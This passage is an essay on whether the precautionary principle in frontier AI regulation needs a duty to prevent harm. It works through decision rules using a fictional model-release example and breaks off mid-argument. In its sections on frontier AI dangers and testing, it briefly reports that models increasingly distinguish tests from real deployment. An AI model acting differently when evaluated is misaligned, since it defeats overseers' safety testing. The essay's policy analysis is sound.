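# The precautionary principle in frontier AI regulation, and whether it needs a duty to prevent harm behind it

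## What the precautionary principle says, and what it would mean for it to rest on a duty

Under the precautionary principle, scientific uncertainty about a serious threat is not a reason to delay protective measures. The principle took shape in West Germany in the 1970s as the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, when lawmakers, without waiting for conclusive evidence, restricted substances they suspected of damaging forests and seas. Governments have since written it into treaties and declarations on the environment, health, food safety and trade, and European courts treat it as a general principle of EU law.

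Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. Their possible dangers are serious and poorly understood, so the precautionary principle is an obvious candidate for justifying rules about them. But it may not be enough by itself, because "better safe than sorry" doesn't specify who should be protected, who should bear the burden, or who must make sure the protection happens. Perhaps the principle works only as part of a prior duty to prevent harm to others, which would settle those questions.

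### Rio, Wingspread and three strengths of the principle

The usual starting point is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which governments adopted at the United Nations Conference on Environment and Development in Rio de Janeiro that June. When serious or irreversible damage threatens, governments may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as grounds for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation. The principle doesn't cover minor or passing damage, the measures have to be cost-effective, and each state applies the approach only according to its capabilities. A government may still decline to act because the remedy costs too much, but not merely because the science is uncertain.

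In January 1998 a smaller group agreed on a stronger version of the principle. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation that links science with the public interest, brought 32 scholars, scientists, activists and treaty negotiators to Wingspread, the headquarters of the Johnson Foundation. According to SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), they objected that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove afterwards what hurt them. They agreed that when an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if some causal links remain unproven, and that whoever proposes the activity, not the public, "should bear the burden of proof". Unlike the Rio version, theirs does not require the harm to be serious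 or irreversible, and it does not mention cost-effectiveness. The participants did want an open process that includes the people affected and looks at every alternative, including doing nothing.

Between them the two texts yield a permissive, a mandatory and a burden-shifting version of the principle.

The permissive version allows action under uncertainty. Principle 15 is the standard example, though its opening statement that states "shall" widely apply the approach is stronger than a permission. Critics object that this version is empty, since a government could comply without ever taking a precaution. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports the philosopher Daniel Steel's reply that if uncertainty must not lead to inaction, regulators cannot rely on methods that stop working when probabilities are missing, such as cost-benefit analysis. Some people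 also fail to comply even with this version, since opponents of regulation have often argued against acting because final proof was lacking, when there was already some evidence of harm.

The mandatory version, expressed in the first half of the Wingspread formula, requires action. A requirement needs more detail than a permission, because people have to know when it applies and what would satisfy it. The economist Alan Randall proposed a general form for specifying this: given evidence stronger than *E* that an activity poses a threat more serious than *T*, apply a remedy more potent than *R*. He also thought that *E* and *T* could be lower where the remedy is likely to produce new evidence, so that an order to run tests could be justified by weaker evidence of a less serious threat than a ban would need. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's objection that the principle forbids both regulating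 and not regulating is aimed at versions that leave these terms unspecified.

The burden-shifting version forbids an activity until its proponent shows that it is safe. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the proponent has to establish safety up to some threshold, where formerly the opponent had to establish danger up to some threshold. This is a more modest requirement than proof beyond all doubt, which critics often take the principle to demand and which no new technology could supply. How strict the requirement is depends on where the threshold is set. Shifting the burden also forces companies to investigate whether their products are safe, which they have a motive to avoid when they may sell until somebody proves harm.

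In *Precautionary Principle*, Munthe (2020), a philosopher at the University of Gothenburg, treats something close to this last version as the idea of real interest to ethics. On his account, when an activity may do great harm, society has reason to prevent it unless someone has shown that the risks are not too serious. He adds a condition that the Wingspread participants left out. Because precautions bring burdens and dangers of their own, any defensible version must specify which of these are acceptable.

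### Prevention, precaution and two kinds of duty

Lawyers and philosophers distinguish precaution from prevention by how well established the danger is. Restricting asbestos after doctors had established that it causes lung disease was prevention, whereas restricting it earlier, when the link was only suspected, would have been precaution.

Decision theory distinguishes between risk, uncertainty and ignorance. Under risk, people can estimate the probability of a harm, as insurers do for house fires from long records. Under uncertainty, they cannot estimate it with confidence, even if they can describe the harm. Under ignorance, they cannot list the possible outcomes. Real cases seldom fit one category. Regulators usually have a vague sense that one outcome is more likely than another, but no figure they could defend.

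The line between prevention and precaution is also less sharp than the words imply. Under prevention, a government may act against a mild harm only if it is fairly probable, but against a catastrophe at much lower odds. Precaution extends this reasoning to harms whose probability is unknown. Some philosophers therefore present it as a modest extension of the harm principle, the liberal doctrine that a government may restrict one person's freedom only to keep others from harm. They argue that if the possible harm is grave enough and scientifically plausible, the lack of a known probability should not stop the government from acting.

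That argument supports only the permissive version of precaution. The harm principle states when a government *may* restrict liberty, even when it is stretched to cover uncertain harms. The mandatory version needs another premise, that the government owes somebody protection.

A duty not to harm forbids causing harm by one's own acts. A duty to prevent harm is wider, and requires taking reasonable steps to protect others from harm caused by one's own conduct or by people and things under one's control. Suppose a stranger uses an AI model to help make a weapon. Under a duty not to harm, the developer could answer that it attacked nobody and that the stranger acted freely. That answer is not enough under a duty to prevent harm, because the developer built the model, decided who could use it and could have put safeguards in place.

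The wider duty also appears in Principle 2 of the United Nations' Rio Declaration, in which states accept that they must keep "activities within their jurisdiction or control" from harming the environment in other countries or in places that belong to no state. This responsibility covers pollution from private factories. International lawyers usually understand it as an obligation of due diligence, meaning that a state must do what can reasonably be expected of it but need not guarantee the result. The declaration therefore contains both a duty to prevent damage, in Principle 2, and a principle about uncertainty, in Principle 15, but no clause connects them. A reader can take Principle 15 as an instruction for carrying out the duty in Principle 2 or as a separate commitment.

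### Why the dangers of frontier AI resist a number

Defining frontier AI by comparison with other models uses capability as a stand-in for danger, which is harder to observe. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) included danger in the definition. They defined frontier models as highly capable models, trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, that could have capabilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. They chose "could" deliberately, because many of the safeguards they proposed have to come before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. They therefore advised regulators to assume that the next state-of-the-art models might be dangerous, which means that deciding which models to regulate already involves a precautionary judgment. They acknowledged that their definition was not precise enough for a regulation, and suggested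 the amount of computation used in training as a first rough marker.

They also gave reasons why the danger is hard to manage: harmful capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep the public from misusing a model once it is available, and models spread. Three years later, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) surveyed research published before December 2025, with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations. There is robust evidence of harms from AI-generated media and of weaknesses in software security, so policy against those is ordinary prevention rather than precaution. For dangers that depend on future capabilities, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theory.

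People find out late what a model can do. Bengio and colleagues give the example of adding large numbers. Models' performance at this jumped once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew. A tester who had not thought of that prompt would have underestimated the model. Researchers still disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. Test results before release also do not reliably predict what a model will do in use, and models now distinguish tests from real deployment more often. A test that finds no danger is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

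Estimating the risk of misuse also requires estimating the intentions and skills of strangers. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. That result reflects the limits of the tests and does not provide a probability. It also remains unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining materials and doing laboratory work still hinders novices.

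The risk of loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it, is even harder to estimate. Bengio and colleagues judged, on the evidence they had, that the systems of the time lacked the necessary capabilities but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. Insurers can estimate the risk of fire from records of past fires, but there is no comparable record for a catastrophe of this kind. By the time there was one, the estimate would have lost most of its use.

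Projecting AI progress forward cannot settle the probability of harm either. Working with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the same authors set out four scenarios for 2030 and called all of them plausible. In the slowest, progress stalls, and systems remain unreliable although they can do in moments some tasks that take people hours. In the fastest, progress accelerates, and systems match or surpass people across cognitive work. In a pilot study they cite, forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it made from 2018 to 2024. The median answer was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record of prediction. Because these estimates are numerical, this is risk in a loose sense. But the specialists' figure is two and a half times the superforecasters',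 and both concern only the speed of progress, which is several uncertain steps away from any harm.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", though they recommend no particular policy. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. The precautionary principle bears most directly on the temptation to wait. It offers much less on the danger of acting badly too soon, beyond qualifications such as the word "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration.

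### Can precaution stand alone?

The standalone view is that the precautionary principle can justify regulation without appeal to any earlier duty. The grounded view is that precaution gets its justification, content or binding force from an earlier duty to prevent harm. There are respectable arguments for both views.

The case for the precautionary principle without a duty behind it starts from a gap in the theory of rational choice. The usual method multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and picks the option with the highest total. This is impossible without probabilities, so a decision-maker needs another rule, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Someone can want such a rule for purely prudential reasons, without owing anything to anyone.

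A related argument concerns irreversible choices. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that if a decision-maker expects to learn more later, an option that keeps other options open has extra value, even for someone with no particular aversion to risk. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rain forest, which people can still cut down next year if they leave it standing now, but cannot bring back once they have cut it down. The argument carries over well to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download, because the developer cannot recall them after release.

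Steel argues from the historical record that people should look for a corrective when they keep making the same kind of serious error, and that delay in the face of early warnings is such an error. In many of the supposed cases of excessive caution he checked, no regulation had followed, and where it had, it was mostly mild and easy to reverse, like the American warning label on products containing saccharin. He attributes the delays to politics, because influential parties stand to gain now while the harm is uncertain or falls on people far away or in the future. Most of this record comes from health and the environment, so applying it to AI requires a further assumption, though his explanation seems to fit AI companies at least as well as chemical ones.

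These arguments give no reason to count other people's losses. A rule for avoiding the worst outcome protects whatever the person applying it already cares about. A company that applied it to its own accounts might conclude that the worst outcome was a rival releasing first, and rush its own release. Defenders of the standalone view can answer that a public regulator exists to serve the public, so it needs no extra duty to make deaths among the public count. That seems right as far as it goes, but a supporter of the grounded view will reply that the obligation to serve the public is already the duty that the principle rests on.

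Munthe argues that if precaution is a middle-level principle, to be weighed against other considerations, it needs a more basic ethical theory to justify it. He starts from the idea that people have some reason not to impose risks on others, or allow others to impose them, when nobody has shown those risks to be minor enough. The idea applies to governments because it covers allowing risks. It is close to common opinion about reckless driving and the safety of medicines, where people object to the exposure itself, whether or not it has injured anyone. But he doubts that the familiar theories can justify this idea, which is a problem for the grounded view. Theories built on rights or justice, for example, tend to assume that exposing someone to a risk is like harming them, which is the claim that needs an argument.

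The grounded view could make the precautionary principle redundant. A duty to take reasonable steps against harm might already cover uncertain harms, since a reasonable person does not ignore a grave danger just because there are no statistics on it. Munthe came close to this position in a 2011 book, where he concluded that society needs a policy with the proper degree of precaution, not a precautionary principle. To be worth defending as an account of precaution, the grounded view has to leave the principle something to add to the duty.

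### What "grounded" can mean

Much of the disagreement comes from using "grounded" for different claims.

Saying that the precautionary principle rests on a duty can mean that the duty justifies precaution. On this reading, regulators may burden a developer on incomplete evidence because they owe the public protection, and they would fail to provide it if they ignored a plausible danger.

The claim that the precautionary principle rests on a duty can also be about content, meaning that the duty determines what must be protected and at what cost. "Take precautions" does not specify what to protect. Principle 15 of the United Nations declaration specifies the environment and limits the cost, so to that extent it does not need the duty in Principle 2. A rule that referred only to serious threats would need to get both from elsewhere. A duty owed to neighbouring countries would call for different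 measures from a duty owed to a product's users, even if the evidence were identical.

Saying that precaution rests on a duty can also mean that precaution is legally binding because it is part of carrying out a duty that is already law. The Rio Declaration is not a treaty, so a state would not breach a treaty merely by ignoring Principle 15. But if a separate rule binds the state to prevent damage abroad, and taking precautions is part of that duty, the state might breach that rule by failing to take them.

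One of these claims can be true while another is false. An ordinary statute can require developers to test their models, and it binds them whether or not anyone has invoked a duty to prevent harm. A developer may owe strangers a moral duty of care even in a country where no court would hear the strangers' complaint. If a court reads precaution into a treaty, that is good evidence about the source of legal obligation under the treaty, but it does little to answer the philosophical question of why precaution is justified.

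### Five questions for any case

Since a single case can support one of these claims and undermine another, it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. What evidence triggered action? The trigger is the minimum evidence of danger needed before precautionary measures are permissible or compulsory. It depends partly on which mistake seems worse. Scientists are wary of announcing an effect that does not exist, while a regulator may prefer a false alarm to a missed poison. Toxicologists commonly divide the dose that proved acceptable in animals by 100 before applying it to people. If officials had a sound estimate of the danger, the case concerns prevention and reveals little about precaution.

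2. What was owed, and to whom? The answer might be customers, the public, other states or people not yet born. Where officials acted on precautionary grounds and nobody can identify an obligation behind their decision, the standalone view gains.

3. What did precaution add? The test is to take it away. If the duty alone would have required the same measure on the same evidence, the principle was idle. If officials would have had to wait for better proof, it did real work, even with a duty in the background.

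4. What limited the measure? Proportionality requires that a measure suit its aim and be no more burdensome than the aim justifies. Steel's version has two parts: a precaution must not be one that the same principle would itself rule out, and among the precautions that remain regulators should choose the least costly. But the limit may instead come from the duty, when it demands only reasonable steps, or from unrelated law, such as a constitutional right or a trade agreement.

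5. Who could enforce it, and against whom? A regulator may be able to fine a company, or a court to order a government to act. An injured person may be able to sue, though only after the harm that precaution was meant to avert. Sometimes the only party able to enforce a precaution is the one that adopted it, and it can then drop the precaution when it becomes expensive.

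## A model-release decision worked through with precautionary rules

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow the release of a new AI model, delay it for testing, or refuse it. The model is either safe or dangerous, and nobody knows *p*, the probability that it is dangerous. The regulator prefers fewer deaths to more, but the example assumes no duty to anyone. If a precautionary rule can settle the decision under these assumptions, the standalone view is well supported.

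The figures are fictional. After release, a dangerous model kills 10,000 people and a safe one kills nobody. Testing catches four in five dangerous models and never fails a safe one. Delaying release for testing therefore reduces the average death toll of a dangerous model to 2,000, and refusing release reduces it to zero.

### Two ways to count the deaths

The narrow count includes only the deaths that the model causes.

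| Narrow count | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
| Delay for testing | 0 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad, the regulator refuses. Expected value, which weights each result by its probability, also favors refusal. Release scores −10,000*p*, delay −2,000*p* and refusal 0, so refusal scores highest at any *p* above zero, even one in a billion. The regulator hardly needs either rule, because refusal does as well as the other options if the model is safe and better if it is dangerous. This is because the scores count only the harms of release and leave out its benefits. The same method would take ambulances off the road because they occasionally hit people, without counting the lives they save.

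Suppose that a safe model would also prevent 3,000 deaths, perhaps by speeding up the search for new drugs, and that 600 of those people would die during testing. A dangerous model would prevent none. Under the wide count, these deaths count against whichever option fails to prevent them.

| Wide count | Model is safe | Model is dangerous | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 0 | −10,000 | −10,000 |
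| Delay for testing | −600 | −2,000 | −2,000 |
| Refuse | −3,000 | 0 | −3,000 |

The regulator now delays under maximin. Under expected value, the best choice depends on *p*. Release scores −10,000*p*, delay −600(1 − *p*) − 2,000*p*, and refusal −3,000(1 − *p*). Release and delay are equal at *p* = 600/8,600, or about 7.0%, and delay and refusal are equal at *p* = 2,400/4,400, or about 54.5%. The regulator should release below the lower figure, refuse above the higher one, and delay for testing in between.

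This is useful even if nobody knows *p* exactly. If experts could agree only that *p* lay between 10% and 50%, testing would be best throughout that range. Sunstein (2024), in *‘We simply do not know’*, calls such cases bounded uncertainty and recommends break-even analysis for them. The method fails when the range is very wide. If *p* could be anything from 1% to 60%, each option is best for some values of *p*.

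The −2,000 for delay is an average. The tests catch four in five dangerous models, which then kill nobody, and the fifth kills 10,000. If the regulator looks at the worst single outcome instead, delay scores −10,000, no better than release, and refusal wins again. Even on averages, delay beats refusal under maximin only if the tests catch more than 70% of dangerous models. That rate is hard to reach when models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

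The wide count also depends on a choice of zero point. It counts the 3,000 as deaths under refusal, but a regulator could just as well count them as lives saved by release, and score every option against a world without the model. Release then scores +3,000 if the model is safe and −10,000 if it isn't, delay scores +2,400 or −2,000, and refusal scores 0 either way, so a regulator using maximin refuses after all. The ranking by expected value stays the same, because adding 3,000 to every figure in the safe column doesn't change the differences between the options.

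The wide count measures what decision theorists call regret, which is how far an option falls short of the best option available in the same circumstances. Its figures are exactly the regrets of the credit-based version. Choosing the option with the smallest maximum regret is called minimax regret. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer it to maximin as a reading of precaution, because it gives some weight to forgone benefits. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson prefers maximin, because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst cases. In this example, minimax regret leads to delay, while maximin, applied to the credit-based figures, leads to refusal. Both sides think they are being precautionary, and they differ only over how to treat the 3,000.

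So the rule leaves open whether forgone benefits count as harm, and the decision depends on the answer. Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, found a similar problem in the Wingspread formula, which does not specify who must take the precautions. They tried assigning them to whoever does or contributes to the risky activity, but noticed that failing to regulate might also count as contributing. Moral philosophers have accounts of how causing a harm differs from failing to prevent one, but someone has to choose one of those accounts before filling in the table.

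A duty to prevent harm could supply the missing judgment by specifying whom the regulator must protect and from what. But a regulator could also rely on a judgment about value, holding that every death is equally bad, whatever its cause, and use the wide count for that reason without having a duty to anyone. This assumes less than a duty does, but it still comes from outside the precautionary rule. The example therefore counts against the idea that the rule is enough by itself, but leaves open whether the supplement has to be a duty.

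### What the tests are worth

If testing were impossible, the regulator would have to choose between release and refusal, which have equal expected value at *p* = 3,000/13,000, or about 23.1%. At that probability, either choice loses about 2,308 lives on average, while delaying to test loses about 923, so being able to test saves nearly 1,400 lives on average.

Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, bases a precautionary principle on this kind of reasoning. He argues that when a harm is irreversible and regulators lack information about its size and likelihood, they should accept a loss now to keep the option of preventing it later. In the example, keeping that option means losing 600 lives if the model turns out to be safe. The idea extends Arrow and Fisher's argument for keeping choices open. It doesn't require a duty to prevent harm, since a purely self-interested investor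 would reason the same way.

Delaying to keep an option open can do more harm than good, though. At *p* = 1%, release leads to 100 deaths on average and delay to 614. Waiting is also pointless if nobody learns anything from the tests. And the 600 deaths during the delay are irreversible too, so irreversibility alone doesn't favour caution. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein points out that when officials delay a decision because they lack information, they probably can't calculate what will be lost by delaying, for the same reason. The example hides this difficulty by assuming that tests catch four dangerous models in five.

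Economists have also asked whether greater scientific uncertainty should make an early decision more cautious. In 2000, Christian Gollier and colleagues found that it should when today's choices irreversibly add to future risk and people expect to learn more, but only under further restrictions. One sufficient restriction on preferences is, roughly, that people's urge to save against an uncertain future is at least twice as strong as their dislike of risk. This result is a respectable foundation for precaution without a duty to prevent harm, but it doesn't cover everyone's preferences or every kind of danger.

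### Sunstein's objection and his exception

The worked example shows what is right in the best-known attack on the principle, Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Sunstein criticises a strong version under which officials must regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk needs only minimal scientific plausibility. He objects that this version "leads in no direction at all", because every available step, including doing nothing, creates some such risk. On the wide count, he is right about the model. Release may kill 10,000 people, refusal may lead to 3,000 deaths, and delay may lead to some deaths of both kinds, so the principle forbids all three.

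On the narrow count, the same principle clearly requires refusal. Sunstein thinks people find the principle helpful because they unknowingly use something like the narrow count. He blames loss aversion, among other habits of mind. People dislike a loss more than they like an equal gain, so deaths from a new technology matter more to them than the lives it would have saved. They also tend to believe that nature is benign and that danger comes mainly from human intervention. Sunstein wants regulators to use a wider "viewscreen" that includes the effects of the regulation itself.

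The economist Alan Randall replies that Sunstein has chosen an unusual target, because most versions of the principle apply only to serious harms and the risks of acting and not acting are seldom evenly balanced. Here they are unequal, with 10,000 expected deaths from release and 3,000 from refusal. If the principle forbade only options with more than 5,000 expected deaths, it would rule out release and permit the other two options. At a threshold of 2,500 it would also rule out refusal, and at 1,500 it would rule out everything. Randall's reply therefore answers the claim that every precautionary principle is paralysing, but it relies on a threshold that somebody must choose on other grounds.

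Sunstein accepts weaker versions of the principle. He suggests matching the response to the evidence: weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify a duty to disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify regulatory controls. He also makes an exception for catastrophes, which he calls the Anti-Catastrophe Principle. When a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability, regulators should perhaps follow maximin and eliminate the worst case. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) adds that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses and, like Steel, points to political reasons for delay.

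If the potential harm is the extinction of roughly eight billion people instead of 10,000 deaths, and the other assumptions stay the same, refusal has the best expected value once *p* exceeds about one and a half in a million. With stakes this high, a regulator who maximises expected value will behave much like one who uses maximin, provided that anyone can estimate *p* at all.

Extinction is also the case where the standalone view looks most plausible. The regulator, the developer and the developer's shareholders would die with everyone else, so each has a selfish reason for caution, even without a duty to strangers. But most of the dangers that governments write AI rules for are less severe than extinction and would mainly harm other people.

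### When maximin is reasonable, and for whom

Maximin is a poor rule for most purposes, because someone who always followed it would give up a large gain to avoid a slightly worse outcome that was very unlikely. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore tried to specify when it makes sense, drawing on conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. Sunstein quotes Gardiner's starting example in *‘We simply do not know’*. One option leads either to $100 or to being shot, the other either to $50 or to a slap on the wrist. If nobody can say how likely the shooting is, the second option seems sensible.

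Gardiner accepts maximin when four conditions hold:

- nobody has reliable information about the probabilities;
- the decision-makers care relatively little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees;
- the options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes;
- the outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Gardiner's condition about gains is hard to apply to the model-release case. On the wide count, a safe release would save 3,000 lives, and the patients concerned care a lot about that gain. In Gardiner's example, one person stands to receive either the money or the bullet, and can decide what the extra $50 is worth to them. A regulator, however, chooses between the lives of some people and the lives of others. Deciding whose indifference to the gain would satisfy the condition requires some view of what the regulator should do for each group, which Gardiner's conditions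 don't provide. A duty to prevent harm would provide one, though a general theory of value would too.

In *'We simply do not know'*, Sunstein makes the related objection that the argument for maximin is trivial when people can remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe by giving up almost nothing, since they obviously should. Real disputes concern precautions that require giving up a lot. He applies this to AI, where eliminating the worst cases would also mean losing "extraordinary gains in terms of money, health, safety and more". Defenders of Gardiner can reply that some outcomes are so bad that no gain makes up for them, which is how the economist Jonathan Aldred interprets the condition. That is plausible for extinction, but much less so for 10,000 deaths weighed against 3,000. It is also easy to be wrong about which technologies meet the conditions. Sunstein notes that two of the standard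 applications of the argument, to genetically modified crops and nuclear power, now look badly out of date.

The philosopher Greg Bognar doubts that anyone needs the rule. He argues that a regulator who treats unknown possibilities as equally likely and maximises expected value will reach the same conclusions as Gardiner wherever Gardiner's conditions hold. In the wide count, setting *p* at 50% gives expected values of −5,000 lives for release, −1,300 for delay and −1,500 for refusal, so the regulator delays, as under maximin on averages. But the 50% rests only on the assumption of equal likelihood, which Sunstein calls essentially arbitrary. The choice of *p* matters here because delay is ahead of refusal by only 200 lives and loses its lead at 54.5%.

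### How far-fetched may a danger be?

Gardiner's demand for realistic outcomes tries to deal with a problem that Neil Manson raised in 2002. As Turner and Hartzell explain, Manson considered a "catastrophe principle" under which the mere possibility that an activity will lead to catastrophe justifies a precaution. He compared it to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible punishment for unbelief is infinite. A well-known reply is that there might be a God who punishes people for believing on those grounds. Similarly, any precaution might itself lead to catastrophe. Releasing a model might end in disaster, but so might withholding it, if that model would have helped to stop a lethal pandemic.

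The obvious remedy is to require some evidence. Turner and Hartzell think this creates a dilemma. If the principle requires only slight evidence, it covers far-fetched dangers, and if it requires strong evidence, it no longer applies to the uncertain cases it was meant for. This dilemma seems slightly overstated, since there are many levels of evidence between a bare possibility and an established probability, and regulators routinely work with them. But Turner and Hartzell are right that the principle doesn't specify which level to require.

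Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, trace the difficulty to classical decision theory, which starts from a list of possible states of the world but offers no guidance on what belongs on it. Instead of either including or excluding a state, they give it a weight between 0 and 1 for how fully it belongs. The weights aren't probabilities and don't have to add up to one. In the release example, a regulator could give the safe state full weight and the dangerous state a weight of 0.05. Multiplying each regret by its state's weight gives a maximum of 500 for release, 600 for delay and 3,000 for refusal. Release has the smallest maximum, so the regulator allows it. If the dangerous state's weight is above 0.06, the regulator delays release to test first. Dominitz and Manski found that weighted minimax regret meets basic requirements, such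 as ignoring states with zero weight, but that a weighted version of maximin often doesn't.

This improves on treating a wild speculation and a well-supported fear alike. But the choice of weight is still subjective, and it now largely determines the decision. Grounding precaution in a duty of reasonable care wouldn't obviously do better on this problem, because someone would still have to judge which dangers a "reasonable" developer should attend to.

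### Whether a precautionary rule can be coherent

Martin Peterson, a philosopher of risk, argued in 2006 that every serious version of the precautionary principle conflicts with reasonable conditions on rational choice, and that people should abandon it as a decision rule. Roughly, his conditions imply that a slightly higher chance of catastrophe must sometimes be acceptable in return for an improvement elsewhere, but a rule that always prefers the option less likely to end in catastrophe never accepts such an exchange.

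Randall objects that Peterson assumes people can list every outcome, rank them all and judge at least which are more likely, whereas precaution is for situations in which they can't. The philosopher Thomas Boyer-Kassem made a partly similar reply in 2017, arguing that Peterson's treatment of uncertainty isn't general enough, that it may be impossible to trade some outcomes against others, and that Peterson's formal statement of the principle is inadequate. If these replies succeed, a coherent precautionary rule is possible, but a regulator could still apply it coherently to the narrow count, which was the problem in the release example. If Peterson is right, a duty that gave absolute priority to avoiding catastrophe would conflict with the same conditions.

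Steel's version of proportionality is a more practical test of coherence. It requires regulators to take the cheapest precaution that the principle doesn't rule out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account of his approach, regulators first choose a safety target, then set the lowest standard of evidence at which they can apply the principle without contradiction.

Suppose the regulator aims to avoid any option that might lead to more than 2,500 deaths on average. On the wide count, release fails, refusal fails because it might lead to 3,000, and delay passes. On the narrow count, delay and refusal both pass, and the regulator takes the cheaper, presumably delay. Steel's procedure thus gives a sensible answer on either count, which none of the simpler rules does, but this depends on the limit. With a limit of 1,500, only refusal passes on the narrow count and nothing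 passes on the wide one, so the regulator would have to demand stronger evidence before applying the principle at all.

Steel comes closer than Gardiner to filling the gap, because his test requires regulators to examine the harm that a precaution may do. They still have to decide whether lives lost by refusing a useful model count as such harm. They also need a reason for the safety target. A legislature could set the target because voters want it, without recognising a duty to anyone. The rule would then work, but whom it protected would depend on whom the voters had in mind.

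### Precaution and innovation in one formula

Industry groups have answered the precautionary principle with an "innovation principle". Since 2013, a forum of industrial companies has argued that EU institutions should fully assess and address the effect on innovation of any regulation they consider. On a modest reading, this is a demand to use the wide count. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto 2025), an unrefereed working paper by an economist at Lancaster University, argues that weak versions of the two principles are compatible and derives both from a single model.

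The model comes from signal detection theory, which deals with how much evidence to demand when both kinds of mistake are costly. A regulator can wrongly block a safe model or wrongly allow a dangerous one. To minimise expected cost, the regulator should block the model when the evidence is more than *L* times as likely to come from a dangerous model as from a safe one, where

*L* = (probability that the model is safe ÷ probability that it is dangerous) × (extra loss from blocking a safe model ÷ extra loss from allowing a dangerous one).

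In the wide count the cost ratio is 3,000/10,000, or 0.3. If *p* is 10%, *L* is 9 × 0.3 = 2.7, so the regulator should refuse only if the evidence favours danger by more than 2.7 to 1. If *p* is 50%, *L* is 0.3, and the regulator should refuse unless the evidence favours safety by more than about 3.3 to 1.

When *L* is extremely low, hardly any result that current tests could produce would justify release, so there is no point in waiting for one. Kaivanto identifies this case with weak precaution and calls it a red light. When *L* is extremely high, hardly any result would justify refusal, which corresponds to the weak innovation principle and a green light. In between, the regulator should wait and monitor. How extreme *L* has to be depends on how well the tests distinguish dangerous models from safe ones. If they are no better than a coin toss, the middle range disappears, and the decision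 depends only on whether *L* is above or below 1, which in the example means whether *p* is below or above 23.1%. Kaivanto concludes from this that when people stop trusting the science, small differences in how they estimate costs are enough to split them into one camp that wants AI shut down and another that wants no restrictions.

This reconciliation doesn't work for strong versions of either position. Some supporters of precaution hold that no benefit could compensate for certain harms, and some supporters of innovation treat delay in much the same way. In effect, each side treats a different mistake as infinitely bad, so the formula can't balance them.

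For the wait-and-monitor range, Kaivanto favours regulatory sandboxes, in which a company tries out a product under supervision, on a limited scale and for a limited time. These limits cap the damage a mistake can do while the regulator learns how likely and how harmful mistakes are. The OECD similarly argues for using lessons from experiments and gradual expansion to revise the rules. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, required every member state to have at least one AI sandbox by August 2026. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, identifies obstacles to setting them up, including the capacity of national authorities, coordination, and the difficulty of making the schemes attractive to companies.

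The method does not extend to general-purpose frontier models. A regulator can list the likely uses of an AI tool for reading X-rays and estimate the harm each kind of mistake would cause. Nobody can complete such a list for a general-purpose model, because its uses are open-ended and include careless and malicious ones. Kaivanto concludes that the method can justify sandboxes for particular applications of these models, but not for the models themselves.

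The formula fills the gap in the release example by making the regulator count forgone benefits. To do this, it assumes that society has already agreed on one set of costs covering everyone affected, including future generations. Kaivanto concedes that interest groups would fight over every figure. A company might put the cost of blocking its model at billions of dollars, while a stranger whom the model might injure would put it at nothing. Someone has to decide how much weight to give each estimate before the formula can produce an answer.

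## Exposing others to a danger nobody can measure: the moral arguments

A regulator needs a reason to count a stranger's losses before putting them into a formula. Moral philosophers usually look for that reason in what people owe each other. Suppose a company has trained a new model and can't tell whether it would enable somebody to kill thousands of people. Its tests didn't find that ability, but they weren't good enough to rule it out. The company runs the model for a year without asking the people who might die. Nobody dies, and later research establishes that the model never had the ability.

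If the company wronged anyone during that year, people have a duty that applies before any harm occurs, even when nobody knows its probability. The grounded view depends on a duty of this kind. If the company wronged no one, the case for precaution needs a different basis.

### A duty of due care

Levente Szentkirályi, who writes on environmental ethics, defended such a duty in 2019. His argument concerns uncertain environmental threats, but its premises would apply equally well to a dangerous model:

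1. People have equal moral standing, so everyone must respect everyone else as an end in themselves.
2. Someone who exposes others to an uncertain threat, without first trying to reduce the possible harm, gambles with their welfare.
3. Gambling with people's welfare in this way disrespects their standing.
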